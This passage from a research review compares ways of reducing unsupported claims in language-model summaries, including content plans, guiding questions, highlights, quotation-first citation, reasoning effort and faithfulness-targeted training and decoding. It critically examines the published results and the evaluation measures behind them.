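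The multi-task model trained on outlines with questions also scored above the direct baseline on all three faithfulness measures in both datasets, though usually by a small margin. In the human evaluation, it scored two points higher for faithfulness and 17 points higher for coverage of the main events. If this advantage is real, it comes from learning to write plans during training, since the model doesn't write a plan before summarising.

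### Better plans helped

To test how much plan quality matters, Grenander and colleagues gave the single-pass model trained on event outlines Claude's outlines in place of its own. Faithfulness rose from 74.09% to 84.57%, and coverage from 43.15% to 74.19%. The gain in faithfulness is about as large as the margin of error, so its exact size is uncertain.

Claude had written these outlines from the reference summaries, so the model received a condensed version of what a person had understood and thought important. No system would have this when summarising a new story. This especially affects coverage, because the researchers could consult the reference summaries when listing the main events. The model also no longer had to use part of its output limit on a plan. The experiment gives an idea of what a nearly perfect plan could achieve, but it doesn't show that Claude could write one from the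 story itself.

Even with these plans, about 15% of the claims were unsupported. Grenander and colleagues observed that the model tended to follow the plan and then add invented material. The accuracy of the claims outside the plan depends on how much of the summary came from the plan, which they did not measure. If 40% of the claims came from the plan and 98% of those were right, about 76% of the remaining claims were right, similar to a summary without a plan. If more came from the plan, the rest were less accurate.

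The automatic measures were again confusing. The researchers write that AlignScore and QAFactEval both fell slightly with the supplied plans, but their table shows QAFactEval rising from 1.63 with the same model's own plans to 1.97 with the supplied ones.

### How this fits with the earlier study

Grenander and colleagues' findings conflict less with the blueprint study than they suggest when they present them as contrary to earlier work. On SummScreen-FD, the dataset both studies used, Narayan and colleagues' single-pass blueprint model was barely better than their direct baseline, and their large gain came from the iterative model.

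The later study did not test an iterative blueprint model. Grenander and colleagues tried an iterative version with event outlines, but it scored poorly and they reported that its output was incoherent. They dropped it and concentrated on the other two designs. This failure is a reason to doubt that the iterative method works with every model and every plan. It doesn't contradict the earlier result, which used question-answer pairs and a different model.

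The rebuilt training blueprints were also much shorter. On SummScreen-FD, they averaged 2.4 question-answer pairs, compared with 28.1 in the originals. One likely reason is that the original method took answers from noun phrases as well as names, while the new one used only names, dates, quantities and similar items. The new version also put each question before its answer, which had given lower ROUGE scores in Narayan and colleagues' tests.

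The blueprints were too short to determine much of a summary. On SQuALITY, the training blueprints averaged 5.5 pairs, while the direct baseline's summaries contained about 29 atomic claims each. Even if every pair led to a correct claim, the plan would not cover most of the summary, so the blueprint results are a weak test of the original method. The event outlines were a fairer test of planning in general because they were longer and the model followed them closely, but they didn't help either.

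### The stories or the model

The study included no news articles or other non-fiction for comparison, so it can't show that stories were the problem. Long input is another possible cause. The researchers cut every source to about 8,000 tokens, but an average SummScreen-FD transcript has more than 8,000 words. The model therefore often didn't receive the end of the episode, although the plans it was trained on covered the whole episode. The position of information in the source may also matter. Wan and colleagues found that it can affect the faithfulness of long summaries, but Grenander and colleagues did not test this.

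All six planners also used the same small model. A larger one might write more accurate outlines or follow them more closely. The study's only evidence on this is a brief remark about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers tried 16 prompts for summarising with Claude, including some that asked it to plan first, and the planning prompts worked worse than the direct prompt they chose. They give no scores for the rejected prompts.

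## Does it help to prompt a large language model to plan or answer questions first?

Researchers can test planning on larger models without any training by asking for the plan in the prompt. The results then depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

### Guiding questions

*Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2023) proposed Summary Chain-of-Thought (SumCoT) for summarising news articles. The model first answers four questions about the article's important entities, dates, events and results. It then receives the article again, with the questions and its answers, and writes the summary. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments with a version of GPT-3 in late 2022, mostly before the release of ChatGPT.

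The SumCoT study used 400 articles from CNN, the Daily Mail and XSum, for which three news experts had written new reference summaries. SumCoT scored higher on ROUGE-L than the other systems, by 4.33 points on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and 4.77 on XSum. These gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because the experts had to cover the same four elements that SumCoT's questions ask about. A model that answers those questions will tend to share more words with the experts' summaries, whether or not its answers are right. The study also told the experts not to add a date if the article gave none, but a model that is always asked about dates may add one anyway.

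Sinha (2025), in *QA-prompting*, had smaller models, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, write the answers and the summary in a single output. Sinha started with ten general questions, about such things as the main topic, the key points, the timeline and the intended audience. To choose among them, Sinha had each model answer every question and measured how many of the answer's words also occur in the reference summary:

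P = |W(a) ∩ W(r)| / |W(a)|

W(a) stands for the words in the answer and W(r) for the words in the reference. The questions with the highest P for a given model and type of text go into the prompt, along with a few worked examples. Adding two questions to the worked examples raised the ROUGE-L score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 26.3 to 34.1. Adding four questions raised the score of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 32.9 to 38.9.

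Sinha describes the summaries as factually accurate but did not measure faithfulness. The only scores are ROUGE and BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning), and both compare the summary with a reference summary instead of the source. Some of the gain also comes from selection, since Sinha picked the questions whose answers overlapped most with reference summaries and reported each model's result with whichever number of questions scored highest.

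Sinha acknowledges that wrong answers could carry over into the summary. In one of the paper's examples, a fire officer describes "a small fire in a fume cupboard" at a university laboratory. The model's answer about the main topic begins, "A large fire occurred at a university." Its answer about the main entities names nobody and instead discusses how hard it is to identify them. A summary written from these answers would draw on worse information than one written from the article.

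### Question-guided summaries from GPT-4.1

Yuan and Zhang measured faithfulness, comparing eight prompting strategies with a plain, direct prompt on GPT-4.1. They also gave the plain prompt to three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5. Their test set had 100 items from each of eight datasets, which cover news, chat messages, Reddit posts, how-to guides, scientific papers, groups of news articles, book chapters and tables of results.

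The question-guided strategy has three steps. GPT-4.1 first writes about four to eight questions on the document's topic, people, dates, numbers and outcomes. In a separate step, it answers them using only the document and rates its confidence in each answer. It then receives the document and the answers together, with instructions to use the answers as a guide to what to cover and to follow the document if the two disagree.

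Another strategy, "plan-then-write", is less relevant, despite its name. Its plan gives the summary's audience, style, length and the categories of information to include. Unlike a content plan, it doesn't fix what the summary will say.

The table gives average scores across the eight datasets, with no examples in the prompt and with two.

| System | SummaC, none | SummaC, two | AlignScore, none | AlignScore, two |
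|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct baseline | 34.13 | 35.27 | 72.18 | 57.58 |
| Question-guided | 32.11 | 31.95 | 62.06 | 62.67 |
| Plan-then-write | 29.51 | 29.85 | 60.27 | 60.57 |
| Key sentences extracted first | 33.83 | 33.11 | 61.72 | 59.51 |
| Each part summarised first | 30.68 | 30.37 | 67.25 | 61.95 |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 34.50 | 35.92 | 72.86 | 70.04 |

Without examples, the direct baseline scored higher than every GPT-4.1 strategy on both AlignScore and SummaC. With two examples, the question-guided summaries scored about five points higher than the direct baseline on AlignScore but about three points lower on SummaC.

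The five-point lead arises because the direct baseline's AlignScore fell by almost 15 points when Yuan and Zhang added examples, while the score for question-guided summaries hardly changed. The lead also depends on two datasets, the Reddit posts and the groups of news articles. On the other six, the direct baseline was ahead by a little over one point on average. The SummaC results were more consistent, and with two examples the direct baseline scored higher on all eight datasets.

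Question-guided summaries were also about 40% longer relative to their documents than the direct baseline's, at least when the prompt included no examples. They contained about the same proportion of new wording. Both measures average over sentences, so length alone shouldn't lower the score much.

### Errors in the published scores

Small differences in these results can't carry much weight, because the tables contain mistakes. The scores for the chain-of-thought prompt are identical with and without examples, for all eight datasets and both measures, although the ROUGE scores differ. On three datasets, the scores for o1 with two examples are the same as that row too. (The chain-of-thought prompt would be a poor test of planning in any case. It tells GPT-4.1 to identify the important entities, dates and events "internally" and to write only the summary, so the model never writes a plan.)

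Some scores also appear to be under the wrong dataset. Without examples, the direct baseline has an AlignScore of 98.38 for book chapters, compared with 66.56 when the prompt includes two examples. Eight of the table's twelve rows have similar oddities, and their scores make far more sense if those rows list the datasets alphabetically rather than in the order of the headings. Such a mix-up would not change the averages, but it would undermine Yuan and Zhang's advice on which strategy to use for which kind of document.

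If the alphabetical order is right, scientific papers account for about two-thirds of the direct baseline's ten-point lead on AlignScore. The scores for those papers are hard to believe. In a strategy called self-consistency, GPT-4.1 writes three summaries from the same plain prompt, and a judge picks the best. This strategy would score 6.39 on scientific papers, while a single summary from that prompt would score 83.49. Yet people rated the two systems' summaries of scientific papers almost equally faithful, at 4.20 and 4.15 out of 5.

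The SummaC averages seem more reliable, and they don't show that asking questions first helped GPT-4.1. Its average was two or three points lower with the questions, but that difference is too small to show that they did harm.

### Human ratings

Two doctoral students rated five of the systems' summaries of scientific papers, how-to guides and tables. The question-guided strategy was not among the five. The table compares their average faithfulness ratings with G-Eval's, both out of 5.

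| System | People | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 4.42 | 4.96 |
| Self-consistency | 4.27 | 4.99 |
| Direct baseline | 4.22 | 4.97 |
| Each part summarised first | 4.22 | 4.98 |
| Key sentences extracted first | 3.98 | 4.99 |

G-Eval gave every system a nearly perfect score and gave its lowest score to the system that people rated highest. Its averages cover all eight datasets instead of three, but that can't explain why it found almost no errors. Researchers who relied on it would have concluded that all five systems were equally faithful.

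Human raters gave the lowest rating to the strategy whose plan consists of sentences from the source. For example, when planning a summary of a guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks, GPT-4.1 did not select the sentence about the final cut, so the summary left out that step, even though the model still had the whole guide when it wrote the summary. The strategy that first summarises each part made a different mistake with the same guide. The guide recommends pieces two to three inches long for cooking and allows longer ones for eating raw, but the summary gave two to three inches as the length for all of them. The published prompt for this final summary supplies only the summaries of the parts and some supporting facts, so the model may have had no chance to notice the error.

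GPT-5 ranked first for faithfulness in the human evaluation and on both SummaC and AlignScore. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to its internal reasoning, but GPT-5 is also newer and stronger than GPT-4.1, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of OpenAI's other changes. Human evaluators also found GPT-5's summaries the most complete of the five and the least concise.

### Highlights as a plan

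A plan made of important passages from the source should at least stay close to it. Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with three open models in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*. They asked each model to write 30 highlights and base its summary only on those. In one version, the model wrote both in a single output. In the other, it wrote the highlights first, then received them with the document in a new prompt.

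They compared these versions with a direct baseline, SumCoT, and LexRank, an older algorithm that selects 30 central sentences without using a language model. The table gives results for GovReport, a dataset of long government reports. FActScore here is the percentage of a summary's atomic claims that GPT-4o mini classified as supported by the report.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: SummaC | FActScore | Qwen3 8B: SummaC | FActScore | Qwen3 32B: SummaC | FActScore |
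|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct baseline | 53.48 | 78.80 | 47.97 | 89.99 | 48.14 | 90.33 |
| SumCoT | 50.53 | 86.27 | 43.92 | 90.14 | 43.48 | 89.96 |
| LexRank sentences | 64.24 | 77.13 | 59.02 | 88.65 | 56.19 | 87.67 |
| Highlights, one step | 59.23 | 88.45 | 46.54 | 85.70 | 50.23 | 86.41 |
| Highlights, two steps | 65.68 | 83.38 | 65.73 | 91.07 | 60.82 | 89.98 |

SumCoT lowered SummaC scores for all three models. It raised FActScore by more than seven points for Llama but barely changed it for the two Qwen models. For Llama, SumCoT's questions therefore seem to have harmed faithfulness by one measure and helped a great deal by the other. The questions were designed for news, and the Qwen models wrote much shorter summaries with them, about 310 to 330 tokens instead of 450 to 490.

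Two-step highlights raised SummaC scores by 12 to 18 points. LexRank achieved most of that gain without any planning by the model, but its FActScore fell slightly for all three models. SummaC compares each summary sentence with single sentences from the source, which probably favours summaries that stay close to the extracted text. On FActScore, two-step highlights improved Llama by 4.6 points and Qwen3 8B by 1.1, but did not help the largest model.

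On QMSum, where the model has to answer a question about a meeting, the pattern was almost the reverse. Two-step highlights left SummaC within half a point of the direct baseline but raised FActScore by 3.3 to 5.3 points. SumCoT beat the direct baseline on both measures for all three models. Its FActScore gain was ten points for Llama but less than half a point for Qwen3 32B. This approach may suit prompts that already contain a question, because the model has to find the relevant parts of the meeting before it can answer.

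Du and colleagues conclude that their method consistently improves factual consistency. The two-step version never did clearly worse than the direct baseline on either measure, but it scored higher on both by more than a point only on GovReport with Llama and Qwen3 8B. They also read 20 examples from each dataset and found that highlights helped preserve names, technical terms and figures that the direct summaries left out.

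In the meeting highlights, the models often paraphrased what someone said in a short statement with the speaker's name instead of quoting it. A paraphrased highlight is easier to follow, but it can contain a new error, unlike a sentence copied by LexRank.

### Lists of facts

Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, divided the work into more steps. Their system, FRAME, uses GPT-4o to summarise meetings as follows:

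- It extracts facts from the transcript, each with the context needed to understand it, and checks them against the transcript.
- It scores each fact for relevance from 1 to 10 and merges duplicates.
- It arranges the most relevant facts into an outline.
- It writes the summary from the outline, adding only facts from the list, and then reviews the result.

For example, a fact might be that the launch will move to May, and its context might be that the team is discussing its mobile app. Without the context, a later step could attach the date to the wrong product.

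FRAME's median hallucination score, where lower is better, was 1 on 50 QMSum meetings, compared with 3 for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. On 50 artificial meetings from another dataset, FAME, the scores were 1 and 4. These differences are large, but GPT-4o graded its own summaries, and Kirstein and colleagues took the baseline scores from an earlier paper. They ran new baselines for a related experiment, in which each summary was for a particular reader. When both systems received the same kind of instruction to play the reader's role, FRAME improved the hallucination score by only one point on each dataset, from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2.

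Checking the extracted facts seems to have contributed little. Only 8 of 150 needed changes, and skipping the check made no measurable difference with GPT-4o. This suggests that a strong model can accurately list the facts in a long conversation, which the small planners trained on stories could not do reliably.

Keeping the steps separate mattered more. When the researchers put the whole procedure into one prompt, the score for omissions rose from 1 to 4. When they merged only fact extraction with relevance scoring, the hallucination score rose to 5, worse than GPT-4o without a plan. Du and colleagues also got higher SummaC scores on GovReport with two steps than with one, though Llama had a higher FActScore with the single step. Asking for a plan and a summary in one prompt may therefore be a poor test of what planning can do.

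All of these experiments used models that are now old. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models from the spring of 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had people judge the results. In one condition, each model listed the three to five most important claims in the source, found evidence for each, and wrote its summary from that list. In another, each model wrote a draft and then corrected it against the source.

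Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test rated the summaries alongside human-written ones, without knowing which were which. The sources were 120 documents of five kinds, from Chinese web novels to European Union laws. The table shows how often the human-written summary beat the models' summaries, so lower is better for the models and 50% would mean they were equal.

| Prompt | Human summary more faithful (%) | Human summary more informative (%) |
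|---|---|---|
| One-sentence instruction | 74 | 75 |
| Detailed instruction | 68 | 71 |
| Detailed instruction, claims listed first | 65 | 66 |
| Detailed instruction, draft then corrected | 64 | 69 |

Listing claims first reduced the human advantage in faithfulness by three points. This is some of the best evidence for planning prompts, because it comes from human judgments of strong models with only the prompt changed. But the effect is small, and Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for it, so it could be due to chance. Replacing the one-sentence instruction with a detailed one made twice as much difference. For most of the datasets, the detailed instruction forbids adding anything absent from the source. The models also did somewhat worse on conciseness when they listed claims first.

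### More reasoning

Reasoning models already write a long text before they answer, and users can often control its length. Varying that length gives a cleaner comparison than GPT-5 against GPT-4.1, because the model stays the same.

Yuan and Zhang varied GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high on how-to guides, scientific papers and tables. Faithfulness fell as effort increased, most steeply on AlignScore and more gently on SummaC, while similarity to the reference summaries hardly changed. They suggest that the model overthinks the source and fills gaps that don't need filling. On Vectara's older leaderboard, however, GPT-5 hallucinated less at high effort than at minimal effort. The two evaluations used different documents and measures, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

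They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash three different limits on its reasoning. The scores below are percentages.

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | News: AlignScore | SummaC | Scientific papers: AlignScore | SummaC | Tables: AlignScore | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2 | 32.2 | 87.8 | 48.3 | 98.9 | 30.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 32.8 | 97.6 | 47.6 | 99.4 | 29.4 |
| 1,024 | 52.8 | 31.8 | 74.7 | 53.2 | 98.7 | 29.6 |

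AlignScore was highest with the middle limit on all three datasets, which might mean that a little reasoning helps and too much does harm. SummaC doesn't support this, since on scientific papers it was highest at the largest limit, where AlignScore was lowest. Each dataset had only 100 items, and AlignScore had already produced some implausible results on scientific papers, so a shift of 10 or 20 points in AlignScore may not mean much.

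A much larger study by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, found small but fairly consistent effects. It gave 28 models the same short instruction to summarise each of 1,800 conversations, ranging from everyday chats to long meetings and film scripts. It then used DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not among the 28 models, to check every atomic claim in the summaries against the conversation and to score completeness by how many of the conversation's key facts each summary included.

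Five pairs of related models allow a comparison between versions with and without reasoning. Each cell gives the figure for the version without reasoning first.

| Models | Faithfulness, all (%) | Faithfulness, healthcare (%) | Completeness, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 96.2 → 95.7 | 96.2 → 95.6 | 60.1 → 71.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95.3 → 93.9 | 95.8 → 93.8 | 59.8 → 68.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.5 → 95.5 | 95.6 → 96.4 | 57.3 → 61.7 |
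| Qwen3 14B | 94.2 → 93.8 | 95.4 → 95.0 | 55.2 → 60.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.9 → 92.6 | 94.2 → 94.5 | 50.9 → 56.8 |

Reasoning helped the models find the key facts, raising completeness by 4 to 12 points, but faithfulness fell by up to 1.4 points in four of the five model pairs and stayed the same in the fifth. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 87% against human labels, so the true differences may be about a third larger than the measured ones. Some of the differences may also come from training, since DeepSeek-R1, for example, is not simply DeepSeek-V3 with reasoning switched on.

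Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5 nano used more reasoning tokens than any other model but scored only 93.1% for faithfulness. GPT-5 used far fewer tokens than several weaker models and scored 96.4%, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, scored 96.3%. Zhou and colleagues recommend large models without reasoning for uses where avoiding hallucination matters most, although a difference of about half a point is weak evidence for that advice.

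The summaries contained about 22 claims on average, so even a score of 95.5% means about one unsupported claim per summary.

The share of unsupported claims matters most for the study's 300 clinical consultations, where a false statement or a missing fact can harm a patient. On these, reasoning lowered faithfulness for three of the five pairs and raised it for the other two. Qwen3 235B changed the most. Its share of unsupported claims rose from 4.2% to 6.2%, while its completeness rose from 72.3% to 78.9%. A doctor reading its summaries would miss fewer important facts but see a higher proportion of false or unsupported statements.

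## Does the gain come from planning, or from copying, simplifying and checking?

A planner can score higher than a direct baseline for reasons other than the plan. A program may have checked the plan before the model used it, or the model may have written simpler sentences or copied more of the source. Checking, simplifying and copying are all possible without planning.

### Checking the plan

Narayan and colleagues added a check to their blueprint models. After a model wrote its plan, a program deleted the question-answer pairs whose questions could not be answered from the source, and the model wrote a new summary from the remaining pairs. The iterative model repeated this for each sentence. In a separate test without the check, they limited the iterative model to one question-answer pair per sentence. The table gives the percentage of summary sentences that the source supports, according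 to their entailment classifier.

| Model | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct baseline | 82.52 | 56.11 | 8.40 |
| Iterative | 84.77 | 64.37 | 20.84 |
| Iterative, unanswerable pairs deleted | 85.50 | 66.56 | 24.12 |
| Iterative, one pair per sentence | 85.74 | 65.42 | 24.80 |

Deleting unanswerable pairs raised the iterative model's score on every dataset, but only the gain on WikiCatSum was statistically significant. It also reduced word overlap with the references by 0.2, 0.7 and 1.8 ROUGE points. The score gains were a quarter to a third of the ordinary iterative model's lead over the direct baseline. Checking can't explain that lead, because the ordinary model had no check.

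The check helped the other planners too, especially on WikiCatSum. The single-pass model's score rose from 60.56 to 64.38, level with the unchecked iterative model. The multi-task model's score rose from 52.09, four points below the direct baseline, to 56.71, just above it. But the direct baseline was not checked, although a program could have written questions about its summaries and removed the sentences that failed. The gap between a checked planner and this baseline therefore overstates the effect of planning.

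Deleting a pair from the plan doesn't stop the model from writing about the same thing. On SummScreen-FD, annotators' average rating for information beyond the iterative model's plan rose from 1.53 to 1.89 out of 3 after the check. Some of that information may be what the program had deleted.

### Simpler sentences

Limiting the iterative model to one pair per sentence worked about as well as the check, with no significant difference on any dataset. In a summary about the author Abraham Verghese, the ordinary iterative model put his birth in Ethiopia and his parents' background into one sentence, while the limited version used two. Narayan and colleagues suggest that simplicity may be enough to reduce hallucination, though with some loss of information.

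The scores don't establish this, because they give the percentage of sentences that are supported, and a longer sentence has more places for an error. If each claim had an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, splitting every three-claim sentence into three would raise the score from 73% to 90% without correcting any errors. Simple sentences may also be easier for the classifier to confirm, since it needs to find only one fact in a chunk of the source.

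The same problem could explain part of the iterative model's original lead. In the *CSI* example, its sentences average 13 words and the direct baseline's average 15. One example is weak evidence, but scoring each claim would show whether the lead depends on sentence length.

### More copying or better rewriting?

Durmus and colleagues observed that errors become more frequent as summary sentences become more abstractive. A method can therefore improve faithfulness just by making a model copy more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to separate this effect from a real improvement in how faithfully the model rewrites.

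They divided the training examples into four groups by coverage, the share of a summary's words that come from the source. They then trained a separate BART model on each group, without doing anything else to improve faithfulness. On headlines from the Gigaword dataset, the four models had coverage of 50.3%, 60.6%, 73.6% and 86.9%. Based on crowd workers' judgments, their faithfulness scores were 71.8%, 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2%.

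These four points form a trade-off curve, which shows the faithfulness to expect from copying alone. A method that improves rewriting should score above the curve at its own level of coverage. Ladhak and colleagues call the difference "effective faithfulness".

Loss truncation, the method that skips training examples with high losses, had 79.55% coverage and scored 87.17% for faithfulness. With a straight line between the two nearest points, the curve at that coverage is

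86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64)/(86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) = 87.78

The table gives the same calculation for two other systems.

| System | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Curve at that coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all examples | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Loss truncation beat ordinary BART by 3.8 points but was still slightly below the curve. Ladhak and colleagues' figures for this dataset don't fully support their conclusion that such methods improve faithfulness mostly by copying more. Ordinary BART was 3.8 points below the curve, and the extra copying would account for only 0.6 points of the gain. The evaluation covered 200 articles, so differences this small could also be due to chance.

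The selector did better than the curve while copying less than ordinary BART. It takes a headline from each of the four models, uses a classifier trained on human labels to reject those that seem unfaithful, and keeps the most abstractive of the rest. When human judgments replaced the classifier, faithfulness reached 98% at only 63.6% coverage. So for nearly every article, at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline, and the difficulty was identifying it. The selector's gain came from checking finished headlines, without any planning.

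A similar test for planners would need several direct baselines with different levels of copying. Narayan and colleagues report how much new wording the reference summaries contain, but not how much their models' summaries do, so we can't place their planners on such a curve. Copying is a plausible explanation for some planning results. In the study that used highlights from government reports as a plan, sentences chosen by the old LexRank algorithm produced most of the gain in SummaC.

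### Quotations as a plan

A plan made of exact quotations can't contain an invented fact, much like the plans in early data-to-text systems. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, tested this approach with Google's Gemini on summaries of several documents and on long answers to questions. The method has three steps:

- Gemini copies relevant passages from the documents, and a program discards any that it can't find word for word in the source.
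- Gemini arranges the passages into ordered groups, one for each sentence it will write.
- It writes each sentence from its group and the sentences before it.

The last step generates each sentence sᵢ from the sentences before it and its own group of passages Cᵢ, with probability p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, Cᵢ). Those passages then serve as the sentence's citations. In the version that people evaluated, Gemini did the second and third steps in a single response.

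Slobodkin and colleagues compared this with Gemini writing without a plan and citing whole documents as it went. Annotators judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence.

| Method | Summaries: supported (%) | Checking time (seconds) | Answers: supported (%) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents cited | 89.3 | 47 | 87.6 | 59 |
| Quotations chosen first | 79.9 | 22 | 94.4 | 35 |

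Choosing quotations first roughly halved the time needed to check a summary, because readers had much less text to search. The cited text averaged 75 tokens per summary sentence instead of 844.

The quotations fully supported only 80% of the summary sentences, even though every quotation was genuine. Summaries of stories still contained unsupported claims when the model received plans from Claude. But many of the sentences that their quotations didn't fully support may have been faithful to the source. Of 109 sentences that annotators marked as unsupported, about 42% had partial support. The missing detail was often in the same source sentence as the quotation or the next one, so a citation to the whole document would have covered it.

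The percentages therefore measure how well the citations work, and they favour longer ones. Slobodkin and colleagues also ran Gemini with a plain prompt, but compared its summaries only with reference summaries, not with the source. Their experiment shows that quotations make a summary easier to check, but not that they reduce unsupported content. In Fierro and colleagues' study, copied questions likewise had a clearer benefit for citations than for faithfulness to the source.

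### Training for faithfulness directly

Researchers can also train a model directly for faithfulness, without relying on a plan. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes summaries and learns to favour those that earn a high reward. An entailment model supplied the reward, so scoring the output required no reference summaries. Roit and colleagues warned that greater consistency may make summaries less informative or more extractive.

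Ye and colleagues train only on pairs of summaries that two measures rank in the same order. In results from May 2026, this method raised BART's AlignScore on XSum from 61.9 to 86.6. When they kept the pairs on which the measures disagreed, the score reached only 78.5. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained less, rising from 86.1 to 88.7.

Some of this improvement may come from leaving out details. When a version of ChatGPT judged overall quality, the trained Llama model won only 42% of comparisons with the original. Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain its choices and found that it favoured more detailed summaries, while their models had left some details out.

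Their study also shows that the decoding method can greatly affect scores. The original Llama model scored 86.1 with beam search and 67.3 with random sampling, a difference seven times as large as the gain from training. A fair comparison between a planner and its direct baseline must therefore use the same decoding method for both.

Training can also target the exact words that are wrong. In October 2025, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four language models write summaries and GPT-4o mark the unsupported spans. They then trained the models to imitate the faithful summaries and avoid the marked words. In their most stable method, the loss for a marked word w is

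−log(1 − p(w))

This loss grows as the word becomes more probable, so training lowers its probability. On summaries of chat conversations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5 on G-Eval and from 0.900 to 0.918 on AlignScore. The comparison is good because the baseline had also trained on the faithful summaries and lacked only the marked errors. However, GPT-4o both marked the errors and produced the G-Eval ratings, so the model may have partly learned GPT-4o's preferences.

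In one of the conversations, Robert offers to collect balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the shop's address. The baseline model wrote that Robert provided the address. After training with this loss, the model correctly wrote that he asked for it. Another method, which subtracts what a model learns from faulty summaries, gave the same Llama model slightly higher average scores, but its summary of this conversation wrongly stated that Pam wanted help with shopping, cooking and cleaning.

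Gains from training models to prefer faithful summaries may shrink as models improve. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, inserted errors into good summaries and trained Qwen2.5 models to prefer the originals. This raised the faithfulness score from 0.73 to 0.77 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 0.84 to 0.86 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with ordinary training on the good summaries. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.93 and 0.96 with either method. Most trained planners have also been small, so their gains might not carry over to larger models.

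### Changing the choice of words or sentences

Other methods leave the model unchanged and intervene while it writes or afterwards. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, published a method in April 2026 that raises the probability of words found in the source. In its simplest form, the score for the next word w is

score(w) = l(w) + δ if w occurs in the source, and l(w) if it does not

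Here l(w) is the model's raw score for word w, before conversion to a probability, and δ is a fixed bonus. Suppose a model has written "The tower reopened on" and gives "Friday" a probability of 0.30 and "Thursday" 0.25. Of the two, only "Thursday" appears in the news item. With δ = 1, "Thursday" becomes about 2.3 times as probable as "Friday". But the item also contains "Tuesday", which receives the same bonus, so the method can't ensure the model uses the right word from the source.

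A more elaborate version gives larger bonuses to words that seem relevant at that point in the text. Three annotators rated its output 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.03 and 3.82 for two rival methods. These averages combine news summaries with answers to questions, and Zhang and colleagues did not include ordinary decoding in the comparison. It is especially important to test this method against the trade-off curve because it is designed to encourage copying.

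In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a method for selecting summary sentences. They expected unsupported content to vary more than supported content from one attempt to the next. A model writes 12 summaries of the same source, then a program splits them into sentences and chooses three that score well for relevance and factual support and don't repeat one another. They call this content planning, although the program chooses the content only after the model has written it.

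For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries of several news articles, selection raised the MiniCheck score from 60.5 to 83.2. Selection relied partly on MiniCheck, so this gain is partly circular. AlignScore, which was not used in selection, also rose, from 59.0 to 72.6. However, the relevance score increases with overlap with the source's wording, so some of the gain may again come from copying.

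People also preferred the selected summaries in a separate test on 100 single news articles, by 61 to 26, with the rest tied or uncertain. They rated the selected summaries higher for consistency with the source, at 4.47 against 4.03 out of 5, but slightly lower for coherence. Only one annotator judged each comparison.

### Comparisons with planners

None of these five studies from 2025 and 2026 compares its method with a planner on the same model and data. The studies also use different measures and starting points, so one can't rank their methods against planning by the size of the gains. A fair comparison would also need to account for computation, since selecting sentences from 12 summaries takes far more of it than writing one summary with a short plan.

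Two experiments come closer to such a comparison. In the entity-chain study, a baseline that wrote summaries without planning and was trained only on filtered references was rated slightly more faithful than the ordinary planner trained on all the references. Cleaning the training data may therefore improve faithfulness at least as much as adding a plan. In the test of leading models from spring 2026, listing claims before writing improved faithfulness about as much as correcting a draft.
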